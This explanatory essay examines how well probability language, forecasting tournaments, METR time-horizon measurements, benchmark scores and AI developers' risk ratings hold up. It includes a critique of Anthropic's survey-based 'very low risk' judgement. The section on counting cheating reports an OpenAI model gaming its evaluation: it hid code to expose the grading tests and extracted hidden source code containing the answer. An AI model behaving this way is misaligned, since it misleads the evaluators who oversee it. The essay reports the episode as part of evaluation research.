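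Verbs and confidence labels therefore lose a lot of information, but ODNI's bands lose very little. Friedman and colleagues stress that even the loss from ODNI's bands was consistent and statistically significant. For forecasters as a whole, though, it amounts to about 0.001 on a Brier score of 0.153, or 0.7 per cent, which hardly any reader would notice. The calculation assumes that readers take every phrase to mean the midpoint of its official band. Readers often don't, so they probably lose more than 0.7 per cent when an agency leaves the numbers out.

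Easy questions do not explain the results. On average, the volunteers made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. The researchers set aside 109,240 forecasts that were both extreme (5 per cent or less, or 95 or more) and made in a question's last two weeks. They split the rest into three equal groups by the time remaining, and the findings were much the same in each. Dividing the questions by region and topic made little difference either. But no question ran for many years, so the study did not test forecasts for the distant future.

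### Is the second digit empty?

The researchers looked for the smallest number of equal bands at which they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. Questions needed 6.1 bands on average, though 42 per cent needed more than seven. When the researchers repeated this for each person, the average superforecaster needed 11.3 bands. In the simplest of their statistical models, an ordinary forecaster of average skill needed between three and four. An hour of training added about 0.7 of a band and working in a team about 0.4, while education, numeracy and style of thinking had no detectable effect.

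A forecaster who needs about ten bands probably still conveys some information with her second digit. That digit would add nothing if she could think of only ten different probabilities, but more plausibly her numbers miss the right value by varying amounts, and better forecasters miss by less. If she typically misses by ten points, this adds 0.01 to her average Brier penalty, and rounding her numbers to the nearest ten adds about 0.0008 more. The extra loss is small because she was already imprecise. But if she hesitated between 60 and 70, leaned towards 70 and wrote 66, rounding to 70 would hide her doubt.

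Detecting a loss of 0.0008 in one person's record would take several thousand independent forecasts. The band counts therefore depend on how much data the researchers had as well as on how finely people can judge. Forecasts from volunteers who answered more questions seemed to support more bands, but Friedman and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from practice rather than the larger sample.

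In a small sample, rounding can appear to improve a forecast. If someone says 75 per cent and the event happens, changing the 75 to 80 lowers the penalty from 0.063 to 0.04. Over a handful of forecasts, chance gains like this can easily outweigh the real loss from rounding. One could instead add random errors to the forecasts and see how large they must be before the score gets worse. But under the logarithmic score, symmetrical errors in the log odds would worsen the expected score even of someone who always says 50 per cent, so this test also needs careful interpretation.

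A more serious difficulty is that rounding to a midpoint not only removes distinctions but also pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle. If only 85 of the 100 events forecast at 97 per cent had happened, changing the forecasts to 83.3 per cent would have lowered the average penalty from 0.142 to 0.128. That improvement would have come from correcting overconfidence, so it would not prove that the forecaster's finer distinctions were worthless. The researchers also tried rounding to the average forecast in each band, with similar results, but this doesn't correct overconfidence. A cleaner test would first relabel the forecasts, as Foster and Hart describe, and then round.

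The scoring rule also affects the results. When the researchers rounded forecasts into seven equal bands and used the logarithmic score, forecasters as a whole still lost accuracy in the five middle bands. But in the two end bands, rounding improved the median score by 7.5 per cent, because this rule penalises confident mistakes severely. Superforecasters lost accuracy in all seven bands under both rules.

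The Brier and logarithmic scores also weight small errors differently. Suppose one forecaster says 55 per cent when the right figure is 50, and another says 1 per cent when it is 0.1. The first error adds about 30 times as much as the second to the expected Brier score (0.0025 against 0.00008), but the second adds about a third more than the first to the expected logarithmic penalty. The tournament can't show how well people judge such small probabilities. Nearly a fifth of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 per cent, and the researchers changed these to 1 and 99 to keep the logarithmic penalties finite.

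### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Testing the worries about people requires a different kind of experiment, in which some participants see or write numbers and others use words. For their 2017 experiments, Friedman and colleagues recruited 3,017 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 407 national security officials at two military colleges. Most of the officials were American officers around the rank of colonel.

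In the first experiment, participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. One version of the hostage story said it was "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound in Syria, while the matching version gave a 65 per cent chance. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who saw them should have been keener to act and less willing to wait.

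The researchers found that numbers reduced support for acting, though not equally in every group. At one college, 199 officials read only the hostage story. When it used numbers instead of words, their average support for the raid fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and their support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The online participants and the 208 officials at the other college read all three stories. Numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points among the online participants, but by only 0.10 among the officials, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make them cautious.

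Numbers also failed to make good odds look better and bad odds look worse. Their effect was largest when the odds were middling.

The extra caution may have come from how readers understood the words. The researchers translated "likely" as 65 per cent because that was near the middle of its band, but analysts in Wark's survey most often put "probably" at about 75. Someone who takes "likely" to mean about 75 per cent would find "65 per cent" less encouraging, and could reasonably be less willing to order a raid. The researchers leave open whether numbers made people think harder about risk or just put them off.

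### Do numbers make analysts overconfident?

The critics have a stronger case about the people who write the numbers. In the second experiment, the 208 officials and 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Friedman and colleagues randomly assigned them to use either percentages or seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". To compare the groups fairly, the researchers gave each phrase and every percentage in its band the same value. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, and the gap among online participants was 11 per cent.

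The people who used numbers claimed more certainty than those who used phrases. The officials' percentages averaged 26 points from 50, compared with 19 for the phrases. Someone who is nearly sure may start from 100 and come down to 90 or 95, whereas someone choosing from a list of phrases may settle for "very likely", which can mean as little as 80 per cent on ODNI's scale. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because people may avoid the word "remote" for a chance of 10 per cent even if the scale allows it. The officials' gap fell to 8 per cent when the researchers scored the phrases by ODNI's bands, and to 6 per cent when they used the meanings people usually give the phrases.

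The damage seemed to come mostly from the weakest assessors. Without the worst-scoring quarter, the gap among officials was 5 per cent, and in the better-scoring half there was no significant difference between numbers and words. The researchers suspect that training or more effort would largely solve the problem. But they sorted people by their scores in the same experiment. If using numbers lowers scores, more of the people who used numbers will be in the bottom quarter, so leaving it out will shrink the gap automatically. Sorting people by an earlier test would have given a better answer.

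Phrases do not eliminate overconfidence either. In the survey of NATO officials, some participants gave 13,480 judgements in words. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 per cent of the time. Statements to which other participants assigned a 95 per cent probability were true 62 per cent of the time. Banning percentages may make an agency's analysts slightly less extreme, but it also makes their remaining overconfidence harder to measure.

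### How fine a scale, and for whom?

The evidence supports at least eleven bands, or steps of about ten points, for the best tournament forecasters, with finer steps near 0 and 100 per cent. ODNI's seven bands are fine enough for ordinary volunteers if the reader can see the percentages. Letting volunteers give finer numbers does little harm, and most do not make them much finer. About half of the tournament's forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five.

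These conclusions apply to people who practised on clear questions and regularly saw their scores. The officials in the NATO survey had no such experience, and every group told the researchers that this kind of feedback was new to them. They could distinguish more likely statements from less likely ones, but their numbers were so extreme that they lost almost all the benefit. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. The two-minute training improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent.

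For assessors like these, rounding can help. Only 57 per cent of their judgements at 90 per cent were true, which gave those judgements an average penalty of 0.35. Replacing each 90 with 75, the midpoint of the upper half of the scale, would lower the penalty to 0.28. This would reverse the tournament result, because correcting the overconfidence would improve scores more than any loss of detail would worsen them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* advises officials who think something is likely to treat its chances as closer to 60 per cent than 90.

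An agency that has never scored its analysts' judgements cannot know whether they resemble the volunteers or the officials. It could have them write percentages in internal drafts, as the Canadian division did, and show readers only the broad bands until it has enough outcomes to tell whether the finer numbers are reliable.

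## How well have error ranges and forecasts for AI capabilities held up?

People who test AI models have an advantage over both the volunteers and the officials, because they can give a model hundreds of tasks and count how many it completes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses these counts to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR expects a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives each horizon a 95 per cent confidence interval.

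### How METR computes a horizon and its interval

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful time for a task, a researcher usually estimates one. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

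METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to these marks. It can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which its probability of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated ones.

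The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours therefore has an 80 per cent horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, but 7.5 minutes if β is 0.5.

To find the interval, METR uses a method called a bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have chosen:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats.
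2. Draw tasks within those families, and attempts within those tasks, in the same way.
3. Fit the curve to this artificial data set and record the horizon.
4. Repeat many times, and report the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the horizons.

Some task families appear twice in a draw and others not at all, so the spread across draws shows how much the time horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to include. For recent models, the interval often runs from about half the estimate to about double.

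*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities obviously differ. But two models can have overlapping intervals even if one is clearly better. Both models are tested on the same tasks, so a draw with many hard tasks lowers both horizons at once. Comparing the models by the ratio of their horizons in each draw would usually give a much narrower range.

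### Errors that the interval leaves out

The bootstrap can't detect an error that affects every draw. METR looked for such errors in March 2026, concentrating on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Few tasks in the suite were long enough to show where Opus 4.6 began to fail, so the estimate of its horizon depended heavily on METR's assumptions.

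| Change to the method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is strange because counting failures as successes lowers the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. The curve has to be shallower to fit those failures, so it falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without them, the curve is steeper and reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

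The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current suite, reports that only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR corrected for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to a suite without noise. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon from zero to 60 per cent.

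METR found that reasonable changes to its method generally left the time horizon inside its published interval. But most of the changes lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models, so several small errors could add up instead of cancelling out. One error was a mistake in METR's software, which until March 2026 contained a term that made the curves too shallow. Fixing it cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

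For 80 per cent horizons, critics disagree with METR even about the direction of the error. METR's alternative curves raised these horizons, sometimes doubling them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they were already about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. In METR's own data, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives the model an unfamiliar two-hour task doesn't know which third it belongs to.

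The interval also does not account for the difference between the suite and real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee with little background knowledge could do in that time. It has also found that AI agents score much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The 95 per cent therefore applies to tasks like those in the suite, and a manager cannot assume that it applies to her own staff's work.

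Results also depend on how well the tester draws out a model's abilities, partly through the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's own. METR could show that its scaffold was better than the alternatives it tried, but could not rule out that a better one was possible. On that point, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

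### How to count cheating

In June 2026, one result depended far more on how cheating was scored than on which tasks were sampled. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

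| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Both of the other estimates fall outside the standard interval of 5 to 40 hours. The bootstrap varied the tasks and attempts but not the scoring rule, so the interval could not include uncertainty about the rule.

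Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success measures how well the model gets past the marking, whether or not it can do the work. Discarding the attempt removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, even though no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

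The same choice had mattered little seven months earlier. Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success raised its horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, well inside the interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An evaluator can't assume that an omitted source of error will stay small just because it was small for the last model.

All three rules also count a cheat as a success if METR doesn't detect it. To find cheating, METR searches the attempts automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones.

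METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and it has warned on its website since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR did not attach a probability to this estimative judgement.

### Measuring the same models twice

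A model's true time horizon is unknown, so nobody can count how often METR's intervals contain it. The closest available check is to measure again, which METR did in January 2026 when it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software. It listed old and new values for seven models, shown below as 50 per cent horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old value and 95% interval | New value | Inside the old interval? |
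| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 | Yes |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 | No |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 | Yes |

Six of the seven new values (86 per cent) fall inside the old 95 per cent intervals. Even if seven independent intervals were perfectly calibrated, the chance of at least one miss would be about 30 per cent. The new values also contain errors. If two measurements were independent and equally precise, the second would fall inside the first one's 95 per cent interval only about 83 per cent of the time, which is close to six in seven.

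However, these measurements were far from independent. METR kept 155 of the old tasks, some of them revised, so about two thirds of the new suite came from the old one. METR notes that its intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, so with this much overlap the new values should have landed inside them more often than 83 per cent of the time. The seven models also don't provide seven separate tests. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 went down and those for all five newer models went up, probably because the new tasks had a different mix of difficulty.

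Some of the intervals were also so wide that later estimates were likely to fall inside them. The old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours. The new one was narrower, at 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours), because METR had more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Remeasuring can't reveal errors that both measurements share. Both suites consisted of tidy, self-contained tasks, and METR used the same faulty curve-fitting for both.

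### Flawed test questions

Many benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare models, report the percentage of correct answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and the best model at the end of 2025 solved 80.9 per cent. If the problems were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent interval would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. This interval allows for luck in choosing the problems but not for mistakes in marking the answers.

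OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which models had often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder reported the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That makes about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, several times the statistical margin. Earlier analyses had suggested an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI development.)

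If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. Yet Epoch AI found that 87 per cent of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Memorisation may explain this, because the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution may pass a test that rejects other correct ones. Correcting the 80.9 per cent score would require knowing how much faulty tests lower it and how much memorised answers raise it.

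FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, needed even more corrections. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the benchmark's problems. Before the update, scores also differed depending on who ran the test. OpenAI had reported about 25 per cent for its model o3, while Epoch AI's best result for the model was about 18.7 per cent.

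METR also found seven problematic tasks in its own suite when it read through failed attempts by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Without them, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that looking only at failures biases the search, because it finds tasks that are unfairly hard and misses those that are unfairly easy. Flawed tasks often distort comparisons between models less than they distort absolute estimates. Here the comparison with GPT-5 hardly changed, because removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28 per cent.

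### What a missed median shows

Commentators often check forecasts of benchmark scores by comparing only the median with the published result. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If she is calibrated, half of the outcomes will be above her medians and half below, with almost none exactly on them. A miss therefore doesn't show that she was miscalibrated, and even a large miss may be unsurprising if she gave a wide range.

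Testing the ranges is more informative. About 80 per cent of outcomes should fall inside forecasters' 80 per cent ranges. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, let participants add such ranges to their forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports the results for 421 forecasters, most of whom read the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a valid range.

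| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
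| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

In total, about 77 per cent of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80. The median alone can mislead. For Cybench, the median was 20 points too low, but 70 per cent of the ranges were wide enough to include the result. For FrontierMath, the median was almost exactly right, yet nearly a quarter of the ranges missed, so many people must have been confident about very different values.

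The 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes, so the 77 per cent is weaker evidence than their number might suggest. If AI companies' revenue had only tripled, most of the ranges that missed on that question might have contained the result. The outcomes can also change after publication. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after its analysis appeared, and the people who run that benchmark had changed many of its tasks during the year. Coverage also doesn't measure how useful a range is, because a range of 0 to 100 per cent would contain every benchmark score.

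The revenue forecasts missed partly because the starting figure was too low. The survey listed revenue of $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The larger error was underestimating growth. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it rose almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

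The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. Participants gave a median probability of 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 for the ability to act autonomously and 30 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated the chance of the last increase, but one outcome can't show that 30 per cent was too low. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of a mistake, because many doubted that a model could meaningfully help non-experts. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its policy.

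### The longer record of AI forecasts

A tournament that began in 2022 gives stronger evidence that some forecasters were miscalibrated about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and events it could score sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had clear answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

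| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' figures imply a chance of at most 2.3 per cent that all four results would happen, and the chance would be that high only if the least likely result guaranteed the other three. The corresponding limit for the experts is 8.6 per cent, which counts less heavily against them. Treating the results as independent would cut the superforecasters' figure to about one in 32,000, but that exaggerates their mistake, because rapid progress in language models drove all four. The institute highlighted these questions because they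 were surprising, so they should not be taken as typical of all 38.

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so their errors did not all come from expecting too little change. For example, they forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

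The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its newer panel about AI more often. In a survey conducted between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the difficult programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

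The miss looks smaller given how few problems the test contained. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. A 95 per cent interval around five out of 15 runs from about 15 to 58 per cent, so the measurement was very imprecise. The forecast was still too low, because the panel had been asked to predict the published score.

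The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked for the longest 80 per cent time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The paper also reports that on 8 May METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The forecasts can't be fully scored until the year ends, and even then a difference of half an hour will mean little, because METR's choice of curve alone can change an 80 per cent horizon by a factor of two.

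METR has also made a forecast with a stated probability. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected how far the horizons of OpenAI's models could grow by April 2026 if past trends continued without a breakthrough. It bootstrapped both the growth rate and the current horizon, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, 13 hours 25 minutes, as an upper limit, which it called aggressive. By 20 March, METR had measured almost 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's model, so this does not test the forecast directly, but it shows how quickly a competitor approached the limit.

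The change of task suite in January makes the comparison harder still. It raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent, although the model had not changed, and shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over a year, horizons would grow about 4.6-fold at the first rate and about 6.9-fold at the second. Anyone scoring a forecast of time horizons therefore has to use the suite the forecaster had in mind.

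### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027 and includes many specific figures. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, developments that the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months.

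One of the measures was uplift, or how much AI speeds up the work of the people who develop it. After the scenario appeared, METR published a study in which experienced open-source programmers gained little or nothing from the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of that year. In a reply to readers, it explained that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. It had therefore overestimated the starting level, and grading only the final level would attribute the whole error to slow progress.

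We cannot tell from the 65 per cent whether the authors were calibrated, because the scenario is a single path without a range around it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said on the podcast AXRP that the timeline had been close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also accepted that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole, but thought it worth doing because it produces specific hypotheses (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)). A calibrated author should expect progress to be slower than their median path about half the time. To judge whether 65 per cent was a surprise, we would need to know the probability the authors gave in advance to progress that slow.

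## What stands behind "very low risk" in AI developers' reports?

AI developers also publish judgements about whether their models could cause a catastrophe, mostly stating the likelihood in words. Anthropic rated four such risks in its *Risk Report* of February 2026. One was that AI would take over research and development (R&D) in AI or another important field and speed it up enough to upset the global balance of power or make people lose control of the technology. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low". It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

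An American intelligence analyst who wrote "very unlikely" would mean 5 to 20 per cent. Anthropic surely meant much less than that by "very low", but it gave no percentage for the rating in its executive summary or its section on automated R&D. It explained that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. Its wording also varied, from "very low" in the summary table to "low" in the discussion of the model's abilities. It described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate R&D in one place and as "not at (or very close to)" that point in another.

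### From a staff survey to a risk rating

Anthropic's argument had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research, which is much harder.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and it serves as an early proxy for other fields.
4. A model that can't fully automate R&D poses very little risk of this kind.

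Anthropic used to support the first step with automated tests, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes Anthropic's admission that the tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that the model had reached the capability threshold. For example, the designer of one set of research tasks had judged that any model scoring below 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

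A score above 0.6 does not prove that a model can match an entry-level researcher. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that good would score above 0.6 in 99 cases out of 100, and a weaker model in 50. If the likelihood that the model is good enough starts at 5 per cent, a score below 0.6 lowers it to about 0.1 per cent, but a score above 0.6 raises it only to about 10 per cent. Anthropic could therefore reasonably go on doubting that Opus 4.6 was good enough, but it no longer had a score below 0.6, which could have made it nearly certain.

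Anthropic relied mainly on a survey instead. It asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. It reported that none of them thought the model could. They thought Opus 4.6 couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the company to decide which work mattered most.

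METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer respondents could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million.

If all 16 had privately put the chance at 30 per cent, Anthropic would have received the same result. The risk of catastrophe would then depend on the later steps. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a drop-in replacement could also automate research fully, and a one-in-ten chance that full automation would end in catastrophe, the overall risk would be 0.3 per cent. If each of those chances were one in a hundred, it would be 0.003 per cent. Anthropic gave no figure for either step, and wrote only that effects on this scale were "at least plausible" once AI could automate nearly everything people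 do in R&D.

In Anthropic's defence, replacing one junior researcher is much easier than replacing a whole research staff, so a model that can't do the first is probably far from the danger. But this defence works only if the staff were confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior researcher, and the survey gave them no way to say how confident they were.

### The five who answered differently

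Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of the five still did not answer the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer.

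Anthropic did not follow up with the 11 who had chosen the lowest answer. Some of them may also have misread the question, for instance by imagining a harder threshold. Following up only on the alarming answers can correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had warned of the same bias in its own work, where it had looked for faulty tasks only among those a model had failed. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

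The follow-up matters because the sample was small. With five of 16 people dissenting, a 95 per cent interval for the share of similar staff who would dissent runs from about 14 to 56 per cent. Even if all 16 had agreed, up to about 17 per cent of similar staff might still have disagreed. A larger survey would narrow these ranges, and METR has run one on another topic, asking 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools in early 2026, according to a summary of its work (2026). But a larger survey would only give a more precise measure of what staff believe, and wouldn't reveal a weakness or strength in a model that they all overlook.

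METR also objected to how Anthropic presented the survey. In the title and opening lines, Anthropic told staff that their answers would help decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached ASL-4, a level at which its policy had called for stronger safeguards. The heading above the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought both might nudge staff to underrate the model.

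### METR agreed for different reasons

METR accepted that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's report did not establish it. In the summary of its original review (2026), METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any key field.

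The lack of such reports is evidence that Opus 4.6 cannot automate an important field of research. Suppose there was initially a 10 per cent chance that it could, and a 90 per cent chance that, if so, somebody would have credibly reported this within a few months. If nobody would have made such a report about a weaker model, a few months without one lower the 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. The 90 per cent is a guess, though, and would be too high for a model that only its developer uses.

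Much of this evidence also became available only after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so it could support METR's judgement in April but not the decision to release the model. A developer that relies on public use to show that a model is safe has to take the risk before it can assess it.

METR rejected some of Anthropic's reasoning as well as its evidence. It thought AI research was probably an early proxy for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument. It also doubted that full automation was necessary for a catastrophe. If AI did all the engineering, ran experiments and analysed results, while people only chose the direction of research, progress might still accelerate enormously. In that case, even complete certainty that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher would not make the risk very low.

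METR was less independent in this review than an outside auditor would normally be. It depended partly on material that Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove any text. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

### Can staff judge how much AI helps them?

METR also doubted that the 16 respondents were calibrated, because of a randomised trial it had published in July 2025. In that trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed the tools had reduced it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

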